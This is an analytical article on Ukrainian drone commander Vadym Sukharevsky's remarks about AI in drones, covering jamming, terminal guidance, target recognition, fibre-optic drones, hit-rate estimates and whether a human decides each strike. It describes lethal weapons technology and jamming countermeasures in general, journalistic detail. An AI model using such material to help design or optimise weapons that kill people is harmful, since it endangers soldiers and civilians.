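# Vadym Sukharevsky on autonomy, machine vision and AI in Ukrainian drones

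## Vadym Sukharevsky and his first statements on AI in drones

Vadym Sukharevsky (many sources spell it Sukharevskyi) is a Ukrainian officer who in June 2024 became the first commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of Ukraine's armed forces for air, land and sea drones. He led it as a colonel for a year. Russian jamming was by then cutting drones off from their pilots, and Ukrainian firms were working on artificial intelligence (AI) as one way around it. His public remarks on AI in drones are few and mostly short. On 4 December 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy approved his appointment to his present post, commander of the Marine Corps, according to РБК-Україна's *Вадима Сухаревського призначено командувачем морської піхоти ЗСУ*. Zelenskyy's tasks for him there include bringing in more technology.

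### Career and the drone branch

In April 2014 Sukharevsky commanded a company of the 80th Airmobile Brigade. Билык (2026) recounts in *Герой Украины Вадим Сухаревский возглавит морскую пехоту* that he was among the first Ukrainian officers to order fire on Russian fighters, near Sloviansk. By his own account in Ukrinform's *All future wars will be unmanned wars* (2024), his interest in drones began that spring, when he told his soldiers that with a drone they could strike a great deal. Later, as a battalion commander, he had a drone accompany every mission, whether mortar fire, reconnaissance or sabotage, and in 2017 his troops near Mariupol began dropping grenades on the other side's soldiers. After taking over the 59th Brigade in March 2022, he used an explosive ground robot there "with great success", as he told Kabachynskyi in the United24 Media interview *A Conversation with Ukraine's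 Deputy Commander-in-Chief*.

Zelenskyy made Sukharevsky a deputy commander-in-chief in February 2024, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy approves candidates for Deputy Commander-in-Chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, and he was responsible for unmanned systems. Brigades had begun forming assault companies for unmanned systems at the start of 2023, and together with the independent drone units these came to more than 60 formations, according to the Warsaw research institute OSW (2025). Zelenskyy ordered the creation of a separate branch by decree on 6 February 2024, and the defence minister appointed Sukharevsky to lead it on 10 June, according to Ukrinform's *Vadym Sukharevskyi appointed commander of Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024).

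He held the command until 3 June 2025, when Zelenskyy dismissed him by decree and gave the post to Robert Brovdi, commander of the well-known drone unit Birds of Magyar, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces replaced*. Sukharevsky said on leaving that his vision of the branch no longer matched the leadership's. Accounts of his next job differ. Cyprus Mail's *Zelenskiy announces military shakeup* (2025) reports that Zelenskyy named him commander of the army's eastern operational command. Билык says he became its deputy commander, which matches the defence minister's announcement at the time.

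### FPV drones, jamming and the kill chain

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera, usually through goggles. Civilian enthusiasts first built them for racing. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they have since become the most common strike drone on the battlefield, and Ukraine and Russia have both raised production into the millions a year. Soldiers attach an explosive charge and the pilot flies the drone into the target, so each drone normally flies only once.

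Two radio signals hold the arrangement together. One carries the pilot's steering commands up to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture back. If the drone loses the commands, nobody is steering it; if the pilot loses the picture, the pilot is steering blind. Jamming means transmitting noise on the same frequencies, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal it needs. (Jammers can also drown out satellite navigation. That matters more to long-range drones that fly to coordinates than to an FPV pilot who steers by eye.)

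The radio link between pilot and drone tends to fail in the last stretch of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If a pilot sits 10 kilometres from a Russian vehicle carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, then when the drone is 100 metres from the vehicle, the pilot's signal has travelled about a hundred times as far as the jammer's and is about 10,000 times weaker. The drone is also descending at that point, so trees and rising ground obstruct what is left of the pilot's signal.

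Armies once kept jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 jammers were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the share of FPV drones hitting their targets had fallen to between 30% and 50% in most units, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps of an attack: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. In a typical FPV attack, the crew of a reconnaissance drone finds a vehicle, and people watching the video identify it as Russian. Someone with the authority to do so decides to attack, the FPV pilot flies the strike, and the reconnaissance crew checks the result. Drones have already shortened this sequence. OSW writes of a "drastic shortening of the command chain", because the units that fly the drones are themselves in the combat zone.

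Jamming does most of its damage at the strike step, while software can be used at any step in the chain. One program may pick out vehicles in a video, and another may steer a drone towards a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. Drones using either program get called "AI drones", so the term tells readers little unless it is clear which step the software performs. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes partial autonomy, with real progress on some functions, especially in aircraft, but human oversight still critical for engaging a target.

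### The briefing of 22 February 2024

Sukharevsky's first recorded remarks on AI in drones came at a briefing less than two weeks after he became deputy commander-in-chief. He was asked whether Bloomberg was right that Britain, with the United States and other countries, was working to provide Ukraine with AI drones that could attack Russian targets simultaneously. "There are such attempts, there are systems," he replied, as translated in Interfax-Ukraine's *AFU Dpty Commander-in-Chief on drones with artificial intelligence at front*. He called using such drones at the front "a very difficult process", and said that individual pilots and units were already testing pilot projects there and that he believed in the field's near-term development.

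This is good evidence that trials were under way, but of little else. Sukharevsky did not name a unit, system or result, say what the AI in these drones did, or confirm the Bloomberg story in any detail. Gwara Media, which relies on the broadcaster Suspilne and dates the briefing to 22 February, reports him as saying that the trials included British drones. Interfax-Ukraine and UNN's longer *Drones with artificial intelligence are already being tested by some units* mention British drones only as background from Bloomberg, and Gwara Media may well have mixed that background with his remarks.

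Sukharevsky tried to explain the difficulty, but his explanation is obscure. He asked how we tell an AI image from a real one, and answered that we do it by the number of fingers. In UNN's English version, that number "is exactly the point that we will need to implement at the front". Gwara Media's editor supplied the verb "overcome" where UNN has "implement", and added a note that AI tools often give people too many fingers.

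Sukharevsky did not elaborate, so his meaning is open to interpretation. He most likely meant that software gets the general shape of a thing right but fails on a small detail that a person would catch at a glance, and that it must master such details before it is useful in combat. On a battlefield, such details might distinguish a working tank from a burnt-out one or a wooden decoy, or a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one of the same Soviet design. He may instead have meant, more narrowly, that drones will need a telltale sign, comparable to a finger count, for sorting real targets from fakes. The word "overcome" fits the first reading better, and "implement" fits the second. The comparison is loose on either reading, because an image generator makes pictures, while a drone's machine vision (software that finds, recognises or follows objects in a camera image) has to process them. Both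 readings place the difficulty at the identify step of the kill chain. In the quoted remarks, he does not mention jamming or who approves a strike.

His caution held up well. Nine months later, Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, still found military AI there in "experimental deployment" and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. The Institute for the Study of War was similarly cautious in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published in the week he lost his command. The same evidence makes his optimism about the near term look less well founded, though "near-term" is vague enough to make the prediction hard to disprove.

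Three days after the briefing, Sukharevsky spoke about drones again at a forum in Kyiv, this time with no recorded mention of AI. The Kyiv Independent's *Deputy Commander* (2024) reports that he said Ukraine was looking for ways to strengthen what it already had, not trying to replace artillery with drones.

### The United24 interview

Sukharevsky's conversation with Kabachynskyi is undated but probably took place in spring 2024, since he cites results for the first quarter of that year and still has the title of deputy commander-in-chief. In it, he makes the statement that sounds most like a doctrine of machine warfare: "If a robot can engage in combat or interact with mines, it should."

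In context, this statement is about casualties, though on its own it could be read as a call to let machines fight by themselves. The sentence before it gives saving soldiers' lives as the purpose of the technology, and Sukharevsky never mentions AI in the interview. He also uses "robot" broadly, to include remotely controlled machines. A ground vehicle that clears mines while its operator sits in a dugout with a control panel satisfies his rule. He was arguing for keeping soldiers at a distance from danger, which an army can do without any autonomy.

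He was more specific about jamming. He compared the front to the Cold War, with a counteraction for every action. Ukraine used more drones, so Russia strengthened its electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Ukraine then upgraded its drones and its own jammers, and Russia responded with the "turtles", which he described as anti-drone systems. As a way past the jammers, he gave the example of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which he called "promising and cost-effective". The drone unwinds the cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. The solution he gave in the spring of 2024 thus preserved the link between pilot and drone, and he did not mention software that could do without it.

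### Army TV, and some words that are not his

Sukharevsky gave an interview on 18 July 2024 to Army TV, a defence ministry YouTube channel, according to NV's *Ukraine keeps up with Russia in UAV production* (2024). His quoted remarks were about the number of drones. According to Shumilin's *Ukraine's UAV forces commander says Ukraine may have more drones than Russia* (2024), he said the troops had received six times more drones in two quarters than in all of 2023. He also said that more than 165 types were in testing or use, and that Ukraine was "clearly not losing" in numbers and might even win.

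Online.UA's *Ukraine can bypass Russia's army by drone number*, another write-up of this interview, is likely to turn up in searches for Sukharevsky's views on AI. Its first half gives the same quotation about numbers. After a subheading, it turns to Ukrainian start-ups that develop AI for drones, mainly Swarmer, whose Styx software links drones into a self-coordinating swarm. One of these paragraphs says that a human is needed only to enable the command to strike. The article credits Army TV at the top and later refers to "the agency" without naming one, so readers can easily mistake the whole article for a summary of what Sukharevsky said.

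The AI passages in the Online.UA article almost certainly come from Reuters. *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Hunder, 2024), which Reuters published the same day, divides the Ukrainian work into visual systems that identify targets and guide drones into them, terrain mapping for navigation, and programs for swarms. Online.UA makes the same division in nearly the same words. The rest of its AI material also appears in NDTV's version of the Reuters story, which mentions Styx, says that a human steps in only to "green-light automated strikes", and includes the remark by Swarmer's chief executive, Serhiy Kupriienko, that people can hardly manage a swarm of 10 or 20 drones.

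The mix-up would distort an account of Sukharevsky's views. The line about human approval resembles what he told Reuters in 2025, but attributing it to him in July 2024 would date his position almost a year too early and base it on a description of a company's product.

### The Ukrinform interview of August 2024

The longest of these interviews first appeared on 27 August 2024, according to *Ukraine uses over 170 different unmanned systems at front, commander says* (Denisova, 2024). Ukrinform's English text followed on 31 August. AI does not come up in this interview either, but in it he gives his clearest description in 2024 of the problem that AI guidance is supposed to solve. He said Russian electronic warfare targets "precisely control links", which forces Ukraine to update its technology very often, especially the connection between drone and operator. He added that operating frequencies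 change all the time, and called these very big challenges for industry and the budget.

The losses he described suggest why the budget mattered. A brigade lost on average six reconnaissance quadcopters per day of fighting, and more than a hundred brigades were in action, which comes to over 600 a day across the army. When he led a brigade, it used 50 to 60 FPV drones a day in fighting of average intensity. Anything a manufacturer adds to such a drone to help it through jamming, whether a new radio, a reel of cable or a small computer, has to be cheap enough to lose at that rate.

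He had also become more guarded about numbers. In July he thought Ukraine might have more drones than Russia, but in late August he thought Russia most likely had more reconnaissance and FPV drones and Ukraine was working more on quality.

Sukharevsky meant the quality of people as much as of machines. He said training perhaps deserved first priority because skilled pilots are the "foundation for success", and an army with plenty of drones can still get poor results if its pilots are not proficient. The figures the official gave Reuters that summer support him, with new pilots hitting their targets as little as 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 50% for most units. Sukharevsky described the drone operator as the "brain" and the "hands" of the work. He even based his forecast that unmanned systems would fight all future wars on the argument he had made in the spring, that a soldier's life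 is worth more than a machine.

In August 2024, Sukharevsky talked about better control links and better pilot training. When the interviewer asked whether many people were willing to join the drone forces, he answered, "Not enough." He did not conclude that drones needed software to steer the last part of the flight, although such software could keep working after the link fails and would require less skill from a beginner.

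## How a drone reaches its target when its radio link is jammed

By March 2025, jamming had led to a boom in drones with automated targeting, according to *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (Reuters, 5 March 2025). The pilot selects a target through the drone's camera, and AI then guides the drone to it. Sukharevsky told Reuters he believed that at least half of Ukraine's frontline drone units were using such systems to some degree, and that most drones in combat would eventually use them. He added that a human must make the decision to strike.

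These are his most informative remarks on AI, but none is a direct quotation, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact wording. Reuters paraphrases the estimate and the forecast, and does not attribute the sentence about the boom to anyone, though he was probably the source.

### From the pilot's choice to the impact

Reuters describes terminal guidance, which is automatic steering over the last stretch of a flight to a target that someone has already chosen. Ukrainian soldiers usually call it last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone as usual, finds and confirms a target, and marks it on the screen. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot picked out a moving truck and flipped one switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying.

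The software follows the target by comparing each new frame of video with earlier ones to find where the marked patch of the picture has moved. Other software turns the drone towards that patch, and the cycle repeats until impact. The camera and the software are both on board, so none of this needs the radio. When jamming blanks the pilot's screen, the drone keeps steering towards the same patch. If some of the signal survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

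The software may need to guide the drone only briefly. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment work within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cross 300 metres in 15 seconds, so a pilot who marks the target from outside jamming range would need automation only for those 15 seconds.

Jamming earlier in the flight is harder to overcome, because terminal guidance cannot help a pilot who loses the video feed before finding a target to mark. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so crews struggled to keep a connection from launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War. CSIS cites Sukharevsky as saying that Ukraine's own jamming also frequently disrupts its drones.

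### Where the guidance fails

The software should help most against moving targets. CSIS puts the delay in a pilot's video and controls at two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone avoids the delay of the radio link, and CSIS says one widely used system can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h.

Soldiers have been much less impressed. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* and said it struggles with, for example, a vehicle driving over uneven ground. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a manufacturer who had been testing for almost two years also used the word "raw" in May 2025 and described the same trouble with moving targets. Their accounts deserve more weight than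 a top speed in a product description, particularly because the manufacturer had good reason to praise the technology.

This may happen because the software follows a pattern in the picture, and the pattern changes when a truck turns, bounces or passes behind a tree. Something nearby may then match the original pattern better than the truck does. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris.

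A wrong match is more likely when the picture is unclear, for example because of a poor camera, darkness, fog, rain or snow. Smoke should have the same effect. But Heorhii Volkov, who commands the drone unit Yasni Ochi, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was most useful once a target was burning and clearly visible. In one operation in Kharkiv Oblast, his team turned on AI targeting only after the first hit.

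If a pilot mistakes a wooden decoy for a tank and marks it, terminal guidance will steer the drone into the decoy even if the tracking works perfectly. Precision is also limited against real targets. Operators interviewed by CSIS expected to hit a tank or trench within a "reasonable" radius, but not necessarily where it would do the most damage.

### Recognising targets and finding the way

Automatic target recognition comes before terminal guidance. It scans the picture for possible targets and sorts them into classes, such as person, truck or tank. Volkov's crews have seen the software misidentify puddles as vehicles because the puddles' reflections look metallic. A system that only follows what a pilot has marked cannot make that mistake on its own.

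Estimates of the range at which software can recognise targets vary. CSIS reports that it has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The manufacturer who called the technology raw said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Both may be right, since many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap, and better cameras give the software more detail. Training also matters. A defence ministry team called Avengers tests recognition software on images kept out of its training data, including tanks hidden by camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets.

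Autonomous navigation lets a drone find its way without a pilot steering it, and is mostly used to counter the jamming of satellite signals. Long-range drones heading into Russia must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. According to CSIS, some of them carry satellite and terrain data, which their software compares with the ground below to work out where they are. They may follow routes with more than 1,000 planned points to avoid air defences.

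A drone can have one of these functions without the others. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine has used heavily against Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly controls its final approach. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, a pilot flies the route and the drone flies the final approach itself. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and found no weapon that combined navigation, detection, target selection and strike, though the Institute for the Study of War had relayed a report in 2025 that Russia was testing one.

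CSIS includes last-mile guidance in "autonomous navigation", and its well-known figures for autonomous navigation mainly concern the final approach of FPV drones. They are easy to misread as figures for terrain matching.

### How much difference it makes

Those figures and the Reuters article both date from March 2025. CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews often need just one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

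The hit rates and the drone counts roughly agree. If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting and a crew keeps sending drones until one hits, the crew sends 1/*p* drones on average. That is 5 to 10 drones at a hit rate of 10–20%, and about 1.3 at 70–80%. CSIS's summary that guidance makes success "three to four times" more likely fits less well. Going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold gain, and only crews who started at 20%, the top of the range, would gain as little as three and a half to four times.

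The figures all rest on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, so their agreement does not show that they are true. CSIS says that several interviewees from different organisations confirmed the success rates, but it cites no trial. It also does not say whether the 70–80% includes drones that crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. If it excludes them, the comparison is between all ordinary flights and only those guided flights that lasted long enough for the pilot to mark a target.

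The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled operators without guidance at 30–50%, and Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, starts from that range and says AI raises it to around 80%. A pilot who hits 40% of the time needs 2.5 drones per hit. Guidance at 80% would halve that to 1.25, which is a useful saving but much smaller than seven drones out of eight. Beginners gain most, and CSIS reports that they can learn to use the guidance in a day or less.

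### Half of the units, few of the drones

The procurement figures appear to contradict Sukharevsky. According to CSIS, Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. The real share was probably higher because soldiers also paid for guidance themselves, but even ten times as many would have been only about 5%.

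He was counting units, however, while CSIS was counting drones. Suppose that 400 drone units each fly 5,000 drones a year, for a total of 2 million. If 200 of those units each receive 50 AI-guided drones a year, or about one a week, then half of all units use the technology "to some degree" and the army has bought 10,000 of the drones. These numbers of units are invented, but the example shows that his estimate can be correct even if almost all drones flown have no AI guidance. His half might also include units that tried the software a few times and went back to manual flying.

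Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the drone software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had fallen sharply by June. He blamed the decline on a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, so he has an interest in blaming that company, but the article also describes soldiers who paid for upgrades, saw poor results and did not want to pay again.

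Their reluctance makes economic sense. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, put the cost of simple AI targeting at about $150 per drone. For a hypothetical $500 drone, if guidance lifts the success rate from 15% to 75%, as the CSIS figures imply, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $870. But if a good pilot already hits 40% of the time and a mediocre system raises that only to 50%, the cost of a hit rises slightly, from $1,250 to $1,300. That pilot does better to buy more drones instead, and Euromaidan Press found that pilots often did so when attachments were expensive.

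In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Its disagreement with Sukharevsky is partly over definitions. The institute does not count drones with machine vision as fully AI-enabled, because a person must still tell targets apart, but Reuters was asking him about drones of this kind. The two accounts of how many drones were in use are therefore compatible. They differ more in outlook, since Sukharevsky expected the technology to take over, whereas the institute found armies turning to something else while it matured. Later in 2025 Makarchuk said the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, which suggests that guidance had not yet changed results across the whole front.

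The evidence from 2026 is much more favourable to Sukharevsky. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) describes the large-scale adoption of AI for terminal guidance, in FPV drones from 2025 and then in "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* that last-mile guidance was one of the most prominent uses of AI on the market and allowed strikes under electronic warfare. His interviewer noted that some units still preferred to guide the drones themselves. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies were using AI-powered drones.

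Tsvyok gave no share, though, so "widespread" could mean a fifth of drones or four-fifths. The scale is also far larger than when Sukharevsky spoke. Ukraine's forces were due to obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*), so a majority would have meant putting the software on more than 1.5 million of them. His forecast looks a good deal better than it did in June 2025, but "widespread" use doesn't establish that most drones have the software.

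### Fibre-optic drones

The "something else" was fibre-optic cable, which Sukharevsky had praised in 2024 and continued to praise. In a Radio Liberty interview reported in dev.ua's *We must use this technology to our advantage*, he called it revolutionary because the electronic warfare systems in which Ukraine had invested billions were useless against it. He said various agencies had approved more than 14 manufacturers in recent weeks, and that their drones could generally fly 10 to 15 kilometres. He acknowledged that the cable limits how the drone can manoeuvre, and he wanted Ukrainian diplomats to ask partner countries to restrict Russia's supply of fibre.

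That report doesn't cover navigation or targeting software. Neither does Espreso's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces strike aerial targets with laser technology* (2025), which is about lasers and also draws on a Radio Liberty interview, probably the same one. In dev.ua's *Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces Sukharevskiy*, a report of his interview with LIGA.net, he credits "mathematics and planning" for strikes deep inside Russia, referring to the work of officers and planners. The slides for his September 2025 talk, *Frontline Technology Innovation*, come closest, listing "Autonomous / EW-resistant modes" under "What Worked", beside backup communications and fibre-optic tethers. They don't mention AI or machine vision, and an autonomous mode could be terminal guidance, terrain navigation or simply flying straight on when the signal drops. The Reuters article is therefore the only record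 of his views on terminal guidance.

A cable and terminal guidance solve the same problem in opposite ways. Guidance lets the drone finish the attack after the pilot has lost it, whereas a cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, able to correct the aim or turn away. The price is weight. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security explains in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* that the spool makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. A Ukrainian soldier in the same article complains about the limited range, and another about the time it takes to prepare the drone. (He told Reuters of a third approach, a carrier drone that takes two FPV drones up to 70 kilometres and then relays their signals. It also keeps the pilot connected, but by radio.)

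Russia adopted fibre-optic cable first and benefited more from it. Its fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukraine withdrew in March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry concentrated on last-mile targeting while Russia chose the simpler method, which proved "far more effective". In January 2026 fibre-optic drones still made up no more than 15% of the drones along the front, an official told Ukrainska Pravda (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026), and troops complained of shortages and defective spools.

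Ukraine has been catching up fast. Its procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 the military had already received more than 92% of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026). At that pace the year's total would pass a million. The National Guard has raised the fibre-optic share of its drones from roughly 20% to 70%, Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026). A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) said fibre-optic drones made up 90% of Russian drone attacks in his combat area, with some cables now 50 kilometres long.

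No cable reaches 150 miles, and cable and AI targeting seem to be settling into use at different distances. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed targets such as radars, where there was less risk of hitting friendly troops. The middle-strike drones that Axe describes fly at those distances and beyond. FPV drones are far more numerous, and most fly much shorter distances, where a cable is a workable alternative. The cable is therefore the main reason Sukharevsky's forecast could prove wrong. If the National Guard's fibre-optic drones carry no guidance software, at most 30% of its drones can have it.

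## The human decision to strike

In March 2025, Reuters paraphrased Sukharevsky as saying that a human, not AI, must make the decision to strike, even when a drone uses guidance software. The article gives no reason for this rule. He may have meant that the law requires it, that it would be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, that the software makes too many mistakes, or only that Ukrainian units worked this way at the time.

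Ukraine seems to have had no law on AI weapons, so Sukharevsky was probably not referring to one. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the CSIS paper on autonomy, told Nover, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI. It had only a ministry's white paper without legal force. Sukharevsky could still have had the general laws of war in mind. As for ethics, the moral argument he gave Kabachynskyi, about saving soldiers' lives, is a reason to use more machines, but it doesn't explain why a person has to approve what they do.

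In a Ukrainian retelling, dev.ua's *USF Commander Sukharevskiy stated that no NATO army is ready to resist*, the "final decision" rests with a human. The word "final", which Reuters does not use, suggests that a person decides just before the explosion, but with terminal guidance the pilot's last decision may come half a minute earlier.

### What the pilot decides

The rule concerns the "decide" step of the kill chain. A commander will often have approved the attack already, but with terminal guidance the pilot decides what the drone will hit by marking the target. The software can then complete the attack without further human input.

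A weapon with a "human in the loop" does not strike until a person approves the strike, while one with a "human on the loop" may strike by itself as a person watches and can stop it.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definitions. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" with autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.

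Terminal guidance towards a target that the pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, so it is compatible with Sukharevsky's rule. According to Just Security, the Russian V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator, which would be incompatible with the rule, and Russia deployed it in February 2025, the same month that Sukharevsky spoke to Reuters.

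His rule is stricter than American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the Pentagon's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The current version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. But the directive includes procedures for testing and review, while Sukharevsky's rule is one sentence in a news article.

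A pilot can make the decision to strike without knowing much about the target. A speaker in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) praises AI for picking out a target a kilometre away and putting a square around it when the pilot might not see it. A pilot who approves a strike on a few blurred pixels is relying on software to identify the target. Just Security writes that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones had software that could identify and prioritise targets. Reuters describes the simpler case, in which the pilot finds the target. Sukharevsky's view of the other cases is unknown.

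### Thirty-six seconds

Suppose a pilot marks a truck when the drone is 1 kilometre away from it and flying at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 36 seconds. If a jammer on the truck works within 300 metres, the pilot can watch and call off the attack for the first 25 seconds but not for the last 11. If jamming cuts the link just after the software locks on, the pilot can do nothing for the whole 36 seconds.

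A civilian on foot covers about 50 metres in 36 seconds, enough to leave a house and reach the truck. The software may also switch to another object, as seems to have happened with the Russian Lancet-3. Without a working link, the pilot cannot see either problem or turn the drone away, so the attack continues.

The human has arguably decided as much as anyone who fires a weapon that cannot be recalled, such as a gunner whose shell is already in the air. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further help, as semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 attack drone could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. The alternative also matters, because a jammed FPV drone without guidance stays out of its pilot's control and comes down somewhere with its explosive.

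But there is a good case that control has lapsed. The pilot approved an attack on a truck with nobody beside it, and once a civilian is standing there, the drone is carrying out an attack that the pilot might never have approved. A shell also lands near the point where the gunner aimed it, give or take a known error, whereas tracking software can carry the attack over to something no person chose. The software has then in effect selected the target. (The Pentagon's definition gets around this, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to attack only selected targets. A drone that jumps to the wrong vehicle is a faulty semi-autonomous weapon, which is little comfort to the people in the vehicle.)

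The comparison with a shell seems fair when a drone is a few seconds from hitting a military vehicle on open ground. It gets weaker as the delay grows and more people are around. Just Security gives an extreme case: a brigade sends a swarm against a particular group of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, a delay more than thirty times as long as 36 seconds. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and nobody has approved a search for each tank, only an attack on the group.

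The American directive contains a partial remedy. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get input, so it would have to break off when it lost the truck. This works only if the software can detect that it has lost the truck, and a drone that has locked onto the wrong vehicle may not detect the mistake. The rule also doesn't protect the civilian, because in that case the drone is still following the right truck.

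According to Reuters, Sukharevsky requires a person to make the decision to strike. Reuters does not report whether he also requires that the person be able to reverse it. In the CSIS paper, Ukraine's "human-in-the-loop" practice lets operators override autonomous functions, and Bondar told Nover that a human has to be able to step in and stop the strike. By the usual definitions, a human in the loop approves a strike, while a human on the loop can stop one. A pilot can do both while the radio works, but jamming leaves the pilot unable to stop a strike already approved. Armies want terminal guidance for jammed areas, where its use therefore satisfies Sukharevsky's rule but not the one Bondar describes.

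### A Ukrainian soldier classified as Russian

Bondar told Nover that recognition software had in some cases misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the Ukrainians who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. She described the human role as more a safety measure than an ethical one, and said that ethical questions were not Ukraine's first priority. Every branch she had talked to told her that it did not trust the technology yet.

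By her account, engineers could already build what this restriction prevents. One chip can recognise targets and another can fly the drone, and together they could find and attack a target. Ukrainian forces don't allow that because the software still produces too many false positives. Just Security describes a similar restraint in the United States. Anduril's Altius drones can perform a whole attack but, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to engage.

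Bondar's story is second-hand, and she names no unit, product or date, but it is plausible. Soldiers from opposing armies look much more alike from the air than a soldier and a tank do, and even software that was right 99% of the time would mislabel one in every hundred Ukrainians it examined.

Her CSIS paper gives a more principled reason, that human control keeps "critical ethical and strategic judgments" with people. Quantum Systems, a drone maker with a facility in Kyiv, also mentioned ethics in explaining to CSIS why it keeps operators in the loop. Both reasons can be real, but the interview is better evidence of the soldiers' motives because it links their caution to a particular kind of mistake.

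Safety is also the most likely reason for Sukharevsky's rule. His remark about counting fingers, made a year before the Reuters interview, was about software getting an identification wrong. This is an inference, since Bondar was not speaking for him. Her example also supports only the part of the rule that has a person identify the target. It doesn't apply to the 36 seconds after the pilot has marked a truck, when the software is following the truck and no longer has to work out whose it is.

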